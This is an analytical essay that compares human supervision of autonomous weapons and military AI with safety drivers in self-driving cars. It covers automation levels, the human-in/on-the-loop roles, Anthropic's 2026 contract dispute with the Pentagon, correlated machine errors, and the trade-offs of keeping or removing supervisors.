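# Human Oversight of Autonomous Military Systems and the Comparison with Self-Driving Cars

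## What a safety driver does, and what human oversight of a weapon means

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in a self-driving test car, watches it drive and takes over when it makes a mistake. Developers use safety drivers because they do not yet know how the software will behave in unfamiliar traffic. On most trips, the software steers, brakes and accelerates while the safety driver watches the road and the car, ready to brake if the car fails to slow for a cyclist. Developers intend to remove the safety driver once they have enough evidence that the software can drive alone in a certain area. The test car then becomes a robotaxi.

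Armed forces face a similar question about weapons and command software that use artificial intelligence (AI). A person can approve each attack, or watch the system and stop it when it goes wrong, or launch it and have no further say. The comparison with cars suggests an answer, the safety driver argument: military AI should keep a human supervisor until someone has shown that it works safely without one. The argument has no recognised author and no standard text. Reconstructed in steps, it runs:

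1. Nobody has yet shown that the system is reliable enough to work safely alone.
2. A human supervisor can catch the system's errors before they do harm.
3. Once someone has shown that the system is reliable, the supervisor may leave.
4. Therefore the system should keep a human supervisor for now, and may lose that supervisor when the proof arrives.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that a supervisor can catch errors. If that is false, a weapon's unreliability is a reason to keep it in storage, since adding a person would change little. The idea that the supervisor may eventually be removed also assumes that someone can prove the weapon is reliable in war, where the enemy is trying to make it fail. Finally, the argument assumes that the benefits of supervision outweigh its drawbacks. A safety driver needs a salary and a seat in the car, but waiting for a weapon's supervisor to act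 may use up the seconds available to stop an incoming missile.

The safety driver argument is only about safety, so it stops applying once the system is shown to be safe enough without a person. Moral objections to machine killing would still apply. The legal scholar Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that even a technology that could tell civilians from combatants better than any human should assist the soldier and not be used "to eliminate human judgement". Someone who agrees with Asaro would keep the person even after a perfect test record.

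### The levels of driving automation

In 2014 SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, published a standard vocabulary for who does what in a partly automated car, and it has revised it since. The standard assigns roles to the person and the system at each of six levels. Its drafters avoided the word "control", as Smith notes. Engineers associate the word with sensors and actuators, lawyers with a grant of authority, and the public with runaway cars.

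| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | System does one, person does the other | Person | Person |
| 2 | System does both | Person | Person |
| 3 | System, in limited conditions | System | Person, after an alert |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

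The duty to watch passes from the person to the machine between Level 2 and Level 3, which is where the summary chart in SAE International's *Automated Driving* has its main dividing line. A typical Level 2 feature steers and keeps distance in a motorway traffic jam, but the driver must supervise throughout and be ready to take over "with or without warning", in the words of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3 the person may look away but must respond when the system raises an alert. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* counts anyone who is supposed to pay attention as still driving, however much the car helps.

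The duty to be available to take over ends between Level 3 and Level 4. A Level 4 car that runs into trouble has to reach a fallback state, a safe condition such as a stop at the roadside, without help. The division is slightly less strict than the table suggests, because the 2021 edition of the standard also allows some automated fallback at Level 3, according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*.

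The safety driver has no particular place on this scale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* ties each role to the design of the system, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. By the same rule, a prototype that engineers intend to drive alone counts as Level 4 even with a safety driver on board. The safety driver watches the road as a Level 2 driver would, because nobody has yet confirmed that the design works. The rule matters for weapons too, because a level or similar label identifies who has the duty to watch, but not whether that person can or does.

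### Three human roles in weapons

Writers on weapons classify human roles by their place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system finds a target, decides whether to attack, and attacks. A system with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person approves. A system with a human on the loop attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. A system with a human out of the loop attacks without approval, and no person can stop an attack after activation.

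States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. Most discussions start from the one in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, which describes a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The operator is a person; Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the latest edition had dropped the word "human" but kept the meaning. The directive defines selecting a target as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank candidates.

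The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these categories to the human's place in the loop. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons have a human on it, and fully autonomous weapons have a human out of it. It adds that the categories depend on the operator's part in choosing and attacking targets and have little to do with technical sophistication. The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, so a weapon can be autonomous in the American sense and still have a supervisor who can switch it off. Anyone who reads "autonomous" as "unsupervised" will misread much of the debate. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered a rewrite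 of the directive.

In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz described three weapons that illustrate the roles. Horowitz is a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive.

The Phalanx is a large rotary gun that defends a ship. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that picks out the threats and fires at them by itself. If the operator can still halt the gun, this arrangement is called a human on the loop. By Horowitz's count, about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons of some kind since the early 1980s, and most of these weapons run on fixed rules.

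Nobody supervises a radar-seeking missile after launch. A pilot launches it believing that an enemy radar is at a certain place. After flying some distance, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Horowitz points out that the radar might be on the roof of a school or a hospital. Yet the Department of Defense classes such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the targets the operator chose.

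So the same hardware may count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on what the pilot knew. A weapon sent after one known radar is semi-autonomous, but it becomes autonomous if the pilot sends it to look for any radar of a given type, because the directive does not accept a general class of targets as a selected group. Israel's Harpy, which circles over a wide area and dives into enemy radars it detects, is close to the boundary between the two. Smith argues that one could describe the Harpy as starting an attack or as narrowing one that a human has already started, and that the two can be hard to tell apart in practice.

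The last example is a drone that a pilot steers by video until jamming cuts the link in the final kilometre. Some Ukrainian drones can then finish the attack alone, using an algorithm and perhaps a stored library of permitted targets. If the pilot had already chosen a particular tank, the software only guides the drone to it. But if the drone selects a tank that matches its library after losing the link, it is an autonomous weapon for the last few seconds of its flight.

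### Where the two scales fail to match

Level 2 driving closely resembles oversight of a weapon with a human on the loop. In both, the machine acts while a person watches and can step in, as a safety driver does. The other levels of driving automation correspond poorly to the other kinds of weapon oversight.

A human in the loop has almost no counterpart on the road. Driving is continuous, and a car cannot wait for approval before every steering correction. The nearest equivalent is a car that proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it. An attack is a separate event that a person can approve or refuse, but approving it does not ensure any control afterwards. A pilot who fires a radar-seeking missile counts as being in the loop, the closest of the three human roles, yet cannot watch or correct anything after launch. The pilot's role is comparable to that of a passenger who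 types a destination into a robotaxi and is not considered its driver.

None of the three roles describes a Level 3 driver, who may look away until an alert sounds. The Pentagon does have a similar requirement, though. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must break off or get further input from them. Getting input resembles Level 3, and breaking off resembles the automatic stop of a Level 4 car.

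The scales also differ in whether the level can change during use. An SAE level belongs to a feature of the car and stays the same when the car enters a tunnel. A weapon's autonomy can vary during one mission as it loses and regains contact with its operators (NDU Press, 2017). A jammed drone loses its supervisor where the enemy is working hardest against it, while a safety driver is still in the seat when traffic gets difficult.

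### Decision support systems

Much military AI does not fire weapons. A decision support system proposes targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. The Maven Smart System, which American commanders use, combines intelligence from many sources in one display and can recommend courses of action. The closest equivalent to a decision support system in a car is a collision warning. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes such warnings from its levels of driving automation because they neither drive the car nor change the driver's role.

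That reasoning is too reassuring when applied to targeting. A person who relies on a list of proposed targets may accept whatever is on it or overlook what the software did not flag, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz told Schneider that he worries more about senior leaders trusting such tools too much than about a rogue drone swarm. The human role is formally at its largest here, since nothing happens until someone decides, but how much that person contributes depends on how much they check.

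*Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon include software that selects targets and directs the weapons that strike them. This reasoning follows the American definition, which is based on what a person does rather than what the system is made of. Targeting software is decision support if a commander approves every strike, but the same code becomes the most important part of an autonomous weapon when its output goes to a drone without that approval.

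### What a supervisor has to do

Whatever their role, a person can prevent harm only if they notice the error, judge it correctly and act in time. A safety driver, for example, has to see that the car is not slowing for a pedestrian, judge that it won't, and brake early enough to avoid a collision.

The conditions form a chain, so weaknesses multiply:

$$P(\text{harm prevented}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{judge correctly} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{act in time} \mid \text{notice, judge correctly})$$

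A hypothetical supervisor who succeeds at each of the three steps 90 percent of the time stops about 73 percent of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A supervisor who is excellent at two steps but almost always fails at the third stops almost none. Examples include a skilled analyst who has no time to act and a quick operator who was looking elsewhere.

A safety driver can see a car drifting out of its lane, but a wrong label on a target often looks the same as a right one. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* grants that human oversight can work as a backstop in settings such as traffic management, where people can see errors, revisit decisions and tolerate delays, but argues that it becomes less effective in a crisis.

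Judging when to intervene is the hard part, even for a supervisor who is paying attention. Breaking Defense gives the example of an AI that mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers, an error the human in the loop might not have time to check. The supervisor also has to recognise when the machine is right. Intervening when in doubt is tolerable in a test car, where braking unnecessarily usually loses a few seconds, but it is not a safe default for a Phalanx operator, who may lose the ship by wrongly stopping the gun.

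The Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators have time to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Phalanx operator has seconds to do this. The drone pilot can do it until the link drops. Nobody can do it once the radar-seeking missile has left the aircraft, so preventing unacceptable damage depends on what the pilot knew before firing.

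People disagree about these conditions and about what follows when a person cannot meet them, and they take three positions. The first is to keep a supervisor until the system has proved it can operate without one. The AI developer Anthropic came close to this position in early 2026, when it rejected Pentagon contract terms that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* in Arms Control Today. The second is to remove the supervisor wherever machines are faster or better. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that safety can hardly justify keeping a person in the loop of a weapon that works better without one. The third is to place human control before launch, in testing, certification (human approval of a system for stated conditions) and the decision to use the weapon. *What Self-Driving Car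 Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) draws on the failures of self-driving cars to call for more pre-launch testing.

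## The case for keeping a human supervisor

People who want a human supervisor over military AI often agree on current policy but disagree about how long it should last. Some would keep the supervisor only until someone proves the weapon reliable, which resembles the argument for safety drivers in self-driving cars. Others think a person should make every decision to kill, however accurate the machine becomes. The difference has little practical effect until a weapon passes its tests, when the two groups would disagree about whether to remove the supervisor.

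### Until the machine is reliable

Anthropic took the provisional position in February 2026, when the Pentagon insisted on contract terms that would allow "any lawful use" of the company's models. Anthropic held out for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to run them. He argued that the weapons would also lack the judgement of trained troops and would need guardrails that don't exist yet. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

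Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that the company was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons. It had offered to help build prototypes in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. That offer suggests the company does not consider killing by machines wrong in itself.

In the interview, Amodei gave two reasons for holding back. The first was reliability. He said AI models are unpredictable in a basic way that nobody has solved, so a weapon might shoot a civilian or a friendly soldier. The second was oversight. Military accountability assumes that soldiers use their common sense, but Amodei imagined one person, or a handful, coordinating 10 million drones, and asked who would hold the button and who could say no. He had raised the same worry in a January essay, which The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO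 warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarizes as too few "fingers on the button".

Better engineering would not remove the worry about oversight, because a drone army that never malfunctioned would carry out an unlawful order more dependably than soldiers would. Amodei therefore has two conditions for removing the human supervisor, one about reliability and one about oversight. The safety driver argument covers only reliability, since a safety driver's job does not include refusing the passenger's choice of destination.

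In the interview, Amodei came close to the permanent version of this argument when he listed among America's fundamental principles the right of military officers to make decisions about war themselves and not hand them over completely to a machine. But Anthropic's formal explanation, *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), gives reliability as the only reason for the limit on weapons and mentions fundamental rights only in connection with surveillance.

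Amodei's statement does not specify an error rate, test or judge for ending the restriction. This is a gap because a provisional rule with no criterion for ending it works like a permanent one. A car developer with no criterion for removing the safety driver would keep the driver by default. The Pentagon blacklisted the company without waiting for a criterion, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

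Others share Anthropic's view that the technology is not ready. Cummings considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons because it lacks reliable reasoning, spatial awareness and the ability to check its own work. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a more detailed technical case to Congress in 2026. Older weapons follow rules that engineers wrote, so engineers can trace a failure to a particular rule. A machine-learning model learns its rules from data, and it may fail without warning when its surroundings no longer resemble that data. Maven's image recognition was first trained on imagery of Afghanistan, and it was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion. An enemy can also cause such failures deliberately. ARI cites experiments in which strips of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system read it as a speed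 limit sign.

ARI concedes that people who supervise fast systems often end up approving whatever the machine proposes. It therefore asks Congress to guarantee operators a minimum time to decide.

These are all faults of current machines, and engineers can work on them. The remedy for Maven was to add satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. Anyone who relies on the comparison with cars assumes this kind of progress, and so has to accept that a weapon's supervisor, like a car's safety driver, may eventually be removed.

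People have also used the comparison with self-driving cars to argue for autonomous weapons. Defense One's *Think Before You Pledge Not to Build Military AI* (2018) grants that an autonomous drone will eventually attack the wrong target, for reasons similar to those that make a self-driving car hit a wall, but argues that people should judge both by their net value. It describes a swarm that searches a building for rooms with armed men and no women or children, which spares the building an artillery strike. If such a swarm did kill fewer civilians than artillery, the comparison would favour releasing it, and anyone who still wanted a human supervisor would need a reason unrelated to cars.

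### However reliable the machine becomes

Peter Asaro, the philosopher whom Smith quotes, helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, which called for talks on prohibiting armed autonomous machines. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine can make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. He argues that nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to kill to an automated process, and that a person must first make an informed and considered decision.

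Part of the argument comes from the law of war. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. Asaro argues that both require interpretation and can't be applied like sorting rules. Under Red Cross guidelines, for example, whether a civilian has joined the fighting depends on whether the person's act is likely to do enough harm, whether it does the harm directly, and whether the person means it to help one side against the other. Each of these criteria takes interpretation. Proportionality takes more, because there is no fixed way to compare civilian lives with military objectives. Asaro thinks the law requires someone to weigh them, so a program that happened to produce the same answer would not have met the duty.

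Asaro compares killing without human judgement to a trial decided by a computer. A defendant has a right to question the rules and how the court applies them, and to appeal to human reason. Asaro thinks a computer could not satisfy that right, however accurate its verdicts, and he considers killing without human judgement arbitrary in the same way.

Authority to use force passes down a chain from the head of state to the private, and everyone in the chain is responsible for how they use it. A commander may transfer a decision to a subordinate because the subordinate is also responsible, and the commander must then supervise. Asaro argues that a commander cannot transfer the decision to a machine, because a machine cannot be responsible for anything.

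Asaro also says the human must have training, information and time to deliberate, and must be accountable afterwards. A badly trained operator who presses a button as targets scroll past does not meet these conditions. Under the argument for permanent supervision, a supervisor therefore has to do much more than a safety driver, because they have to think about the people who will die rather than only recognise danger and brake.

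The obvious objection to requiring a human supervisor is that more people may die. Suppose an autonomous weapon would kill five civilians in every hundred attacks, and people using the same software as an adviser would kill eight. Asaro's rule would still require the advisory arrangement, despite the three extra deaths. He expects this arrangement to retain the machine's accuracy, but it does so only if people overrule the machine mostly when it is wrong. If they don't, anyone who defends the rule as permanent has to argue that human judgement is valuable enough in itself to justify some extra deaths. Test results cannot settle that disagreement, because both sides may accept the same figures.

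Another objection to the dignity argument is that self-driving cars also make decisions that kill people, yet few people call those deaths violations of human dignity. Defenders of Asaro's position can reply that a death on the road is an accident the car's designers tried to prevent, while a weapon aimed at people kills them when it works as intended. I find no equivalent reply for weapons aimed only at objects.

 

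When a Phalanx shoots down an uncrewed missile nobody dies, so Asaro's principle gives little reason to stop the gun from firing alone.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) supports a draft treaty, under discussion in Geneva, that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It argues that these weapons miss subtle clues to human intentions, that biased algorithms could disproportionately harm women, people of color and people with disabilities, and that opaque systems make it hard to hold an operator or developer accountable. Better software could in principle reduce the missed clues and the bias, so accountability is the stronger ground for a lasting ban. Even an accurate weapon will sometimes kill the wrong person, and someone must answer for it.

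### Seeing that a permitted target is the wrong one

Both versions rely on the claim that a person can tell from context when a permitted target still should not be attacked. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted American policy on autonomy in weapons, gives an example in *Army of None* from his earlier service as an Army sniper. In 2004 his team was hiding on an Afghan mountainside when a girl of five or six walked a slow loop around them with two goats, reporting their position to the Taliban by radio. By Scharre's reading of the law of war, she was taking part in hostilities and was therefore a lawful target. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her. He argues that a machine instructed to attack lawful combatants would have shot her.

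A programmer could cover this girl's case by adding a rule against attacking children. The argument for a human supervisor is stronger in situations that nobody thought to write a rule for, and the best-known of those is Stanislav Petrov's.

On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a new satellite warning system reported an American missile launch. It then reported four more and gave its highest level of confidence. Petrov doubted the warning because a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radar operators he called could see nothing. He thought the odds of a real attack were even, but told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm.

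Petrov's case shows that a person can use knowledge the machine lacks, such as an idea of what a nuclear war would look like. It does not prove that he prevented a war, because, as Scharre (2016) acknowledges in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had reported a genuine attack. Soviet doctrine required Petrov to report the warning, so a more obedient officer might have been no help. His judgment was also close to a guess, since he put the odds at even.

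In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the Afghan mountains in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

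Ramos nevertheless argues for keeping a human involved in lethal decisions in close ground combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but that a machine cannot judge intent in a street full of rubble, civilians and disguised fighters. A child crouching at the roadside, for example, may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

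Ramos's own case only partly supports keeping a human supervisor. A trained, experienced human was in the loop, and the shooting still happened. The case supports the point about responsibility, because Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision was his. But it cannot show whether a machine would have done better. Software that received the same intercepts and sightings might well have recommended firing too.

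Petrov could compare the satellite warning with radar, which had detected nothing, while every report that reached Ramos agreed. Human judgement seems most useful when the supervisor has a source of information independent of the system. A supervisor who sees only the weapon's own display is closer to Ramos's position.

### One mistake or a thousand

Another of Scharre's arguments for a supervisor concerns how far a mistake spreads, and it holds even if people make more mistakes than machines. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do between when it starts to fail and when a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's warhead, ammunition, speed and range, and on how soon someone can step in.

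Scharre compares weapons that could carry the same radar seeker, and supposes that it misidentifies friendly radars as enemy ones. A homing missile flies for about four and a half minutes and searches only a small area, and its crew can stop launching more. A Harpy can search for over two and a half hours, but it destroys itself on its first wrong target. A reusable drone that attacked without approval could go on hitting friendly radars until it ran out of missiles. If each attack needed approval, an operator could stop the attacks after the first mistake.

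A software flaw in an autonomous weapon becomes more dangerous when an army fields many copies, because every copy probably has the same flaw. By contrast, Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make exactly the same mistake.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether errors are spread across many battles or concentrated in one. Suppose 1,000 operators each make one decision in a battle, and each errs 2 percent of the time, independently of the others. The army can expect about 20 wrong attacks and will almost never see more than 40. Now suppose 1,000 autonomous weapons share a flaw that appears in one battle out of a hundred and misdirects all of them. They average 10 wrong attacks per battle, half the human figure, but 99 battles have no errors and one has 1,000.

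Most real cases lie between these extremes. If $N$ decision-makers each err with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two of their errors is $\rho$, the variance in the number of errors is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

With 1,000 decision-makers, a correlation of only 0.01 between their errors makes the variance in the total number of errors about eleven times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. A weapon can therefore have an excellent test record and still be at risk of making many errors on the same day, with disastrous results.

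A supervisor can help even without catching the first error. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft despite having human operators. Scharre argues that the operators at least stopped each incident from turning into mass fratricide, since they could halt the system once they saw something was wrong. But ARI points out that the second shoot-down happened after the Army had introduced a precaution to restore human control. An officer ordered launchers to a ready state, apparently without realising or remembering that this would make them fire.

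Scharre applies the same reasoning to cars. A steering wheel gives only the illusion of control to someone who isn't paying attention in fast, dense traffic, but an attentive person in a slow car could stop it from hitting one pedestrian after another.

But soldiers can fail together too. Ramos's snipers and machine gunners were wrong at the same moment, and units that share bad intelligence or an unlawful order can do far greater harm. *Crimes of Dispassion* cites colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide as episodes of systematic violence, and people organised all of them. In the formula, the correlation between human errors is above zero, and sometimes well above it.

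This weakens Scharre's contrast but doesn't remove it. An order to commit a massacre has to pass through many people, any of whom may question, delay or refuse it. Scharre gives the example of a radio message to attack friendly forces, which soldiers would probably dismiss as an enemy trick. Genocides show how often people fail to refuse, but their organisers still had to persuade or force large numbers of people to cooperate. Identical drones provide no such obstacle. Engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every drone, while retraining an army takes years, but this advantage only helps if someone can stop the weapons in the meantime.

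The objection does change what kind of supervision makes sense. An officer who watches a thousand drones on one screen is a single point of failure, much like the software, and a hundred officers who rely on the same faulty display may all approve the same wrong target. To get the protection Scharre describes, an army would need several supervisors with separate sources of information, each able to stop the weapons independently. It would then lose much of the saving in personnel that makes large drone fleets attractive.

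## The case for removing the supervisor where machines are faster or better

Several independent supervisors might make a drone fleet safer, but each would have to keep up with it. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, doubt that people can. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), they criticise the Pentagon's plan to let software advise while people make the high-stakes decisions. The plan assumes that people and machines have different strengths, so the two together will outperform either alone. Hill and Gerras think this stops being true when decisions arrive at machine speed.

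### How a bottleneck changes the supervisor

The title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they fall behind and hide the extra chocolates in their mouths and hats. Their boss sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

Hill and Gerras predict a similar sequence in war. More sensors and drones produce more decisions and leave less time for each. Delays add up because by the time an officer approves one action, the situation has changed for the next. Decisions queue up, and the officer, who cannot slow events, starts to decide badly, late or not at all. Asking for help is useless when everyone is overloaded, and giving up goes against military culture, so the officer improvises.

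Officers can clear the queue by bundling approvals. An officer who approves an attack on "all launchers in the valley" makes one decision instead of thirty, but may not have looked at any particular launcher. The army can still say it has a human in the loop, though in practice the officer is closer to being on the loop. Officers can also defer to the machine and skip the checks that procedure requires.

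The officer may also change the software's settings without permission by marking decisions as less urgent, asking for summaries instead of details, or letting the system handle more cases alone. This eases the officer's workload but may disrupt colleagues whose work depends on the old settings. Hill and Gerras cite Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small deviations in complex, tightly linked systems can combine into large failures.

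All of this is a prediction, which Hill and Gerras base on reported cases and on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. In one case, an Israeli intelligence officer described being little more than a "stamp of approval" for a targeting program. Hill and Gerras did not run an experiment comparing a supervised system with an unsupervised one.

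The argument for removing the supervisor is strongest where the enemy sets the pace, as in missile defence. An army that generates bombing targets faster than its officers can check them has chosen that pace, and could shorten the list or assign more people to it. Hill and Gerras would answer that a faster enemy will punish any army that slows down. Their final essay, *Beyond Belief*, quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." That may be true against an equal opponent, but it is less convincing when one side controls the sky and can strike a building tomorrow instead of today.

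The bottleneck is also not evidence that the machine would do well alone, because a supervisor can be overloaded while the weapon is unreliable. Hill and Gerras accept that this has to be tested, and they want proof from realistic simulated battles that AI systems outperform human experts. They agree on that point with people who make the safety driver argument, but disagree with them about what the supervisor contributes in the meantime and how confident anyone should be that the machine will eventually pass.

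### Ninety seconds to stop a missile

In All-In's podcast interview *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a case where the enemy determines how fast the United States must respond. If China launched a hypersonic missile, the United States would have about 90 seconds before the missile separated and released decoys. The planned Golden Dome defence system would try to hit it from space. Michael said that a person could not react in time and might not be able to tell by eye which object to hit. He considered an autonomous response low-risk because it would happen in space, against something trying to hit the United States.

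Michael's second example, also reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, was a laser that shoots down drones attacking a base while the soldiers are asleep. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for both cases during the contract talks, but he wanted general permission because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Pirate Wires (2026) noted that Anthropic called his account of the exchange "patently false".

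An operator could approve the shot within ninety seconds, but if only the software can tell the warhead from the decoys, the operator would mostly be repeating the software's answer. Unlike Petrov, the operator would have no independent source to check it against.

Michael's example is therefore a good argument against requiring approval for every shot, but a weaker one against having a human on the loop. An officer could supervise Golden Dome much as a ship's crew supervises the Phalanx, and halt it between attacks if it starts targeting the wrong objects. Aegis, a larger ship defence system, can engage more than 100 targets at once, and its commander chooses in advance how much autonomy it has against each kind of threat.

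It is also unclear how much the Golden Dome example has to do with Anthropic's models. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that since the 1980s, the Patriot and the guns that defend ships have been able to detect and fire at threats faster than any human. They think software on a weapon should be narrow, and they don't yet see what a large language model would add. A general-purpose model would also need far more testing. If they are right, Golden Dome could be fully automatic and it would still be an open question whether a model like Claude should control a weapon.

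### The machine and the tired soldier

Supervisors might also be removed where machines make fewer mistakes than people. Michael said that a driverless car looks frightening but can be safer than one with a driver. After mentioning a Kuwaiti aircraft that had hit an American one by mistake, he called the case for autonomy in weapons "the same self driving argument to a degree".

The legal scholar Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics judge autonomous weapons against a soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and stays calm, and that no such soldier exists. In one study he cites, 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16 percent more likely to shoot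 at a target by mistake. Researchers who put Army Rangers and Navy SEALs through simulated combat found greater mental impairment than alcohol intoxication causes.

Heller connects this research with real disasters. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Heller cites an analysis that blames confirmation bias, because the captain had tentatively decided that the aircraft was hostile and disregarded crew members' suggestions that it might be civilian. An Air Force general found the same bias behind a 2021 drone strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Operators were expecting a suicide attack from a car of a particular make and model, and ignored signs that they had found a different car.

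Experience may not protect soldiers from such errors. In *Meat Versus Machines*, the first essay in their series, Hill and Gerras cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people should trust expert intuition only when the expert has practised repeatedly in a predictable setting and received quick, clear feedback. Firefighters may get that kind of practice, but soldiers rarely do, because wars are unpredictable and a soldier who makes a bad decision may die before learning from it.

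The studies Heller cites show that people perform badly under stress, but they did not give a weapon the same test as the exhausted cadets. A robotaxi developer has better evidence because it can compare its cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers on the same streets. Heller's evidence also mostly concerns the person doing the shooting. A supervisor in a command post can work shorter shifts and may be far less frightened than a soldier under fire, so the relevant comparison is between a machine alone and a machine with a reasonably rested supervisor.

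### When a supervisor lowers expected harm

The philosopher Davidovic (2022) states the principle behind this position in the War on the Rocks essay *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*. Whether a weapon works better with a human in the loop is a factual question, and the answer can differ between weapons. If the weapon works better alone, safety cannot be the reason to keep the person. Davidovic applies this to ship defences that must react at superhuman speed and to swarms of hundreds of drones that share information and keep changing course.

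A supervisor prevents some wrongful attacks but also some correct ones. The figures below are invented, but they show how to weigh these effects.

Suppose a machine errs in 1 of every 1,000 engagements, and a supervisor stops half of the errors but also stops 2 percent of the correct engagements, through misplaced doubt or delay. In 100,000 engagements, the machine makes 100 errors and the supervisor prevents 50 of them. The supervisor also blocks 1,998 of the 99,900 correct engagements, or about 40 for each error prevented. Supervision is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is at least about 40 times as bad as a missed correct one.

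In general, let $p$ be the machine's error rate, $s$ the share of errors the supervisor stops, and $f$ the share of correct engagements the supervisor stops. If a wrongful attack costs $W$ and a missed correct one costs $M$, a supervisor lowers expected harm when

$$p\,s\,W > (1-p)\,f\,M, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{W}{M} > \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,s}.$$

The break-even ratio rises as the machine improves, because the supervisor has fewer errors to catch and just as many chances to interfere. With the same invented supervisor and 100,000 engagements:

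| Machine's error rate | Errors prevented | Correct engagements blocked | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 1,980 | About 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 1,998 | About 40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | About 2,000 | About 400 |

This supports part of the safety driver argument, since a supervisor who is useful at first may become a hindrance once the machine is reliable enough. How reliable it must be depends on what the weapon is for.

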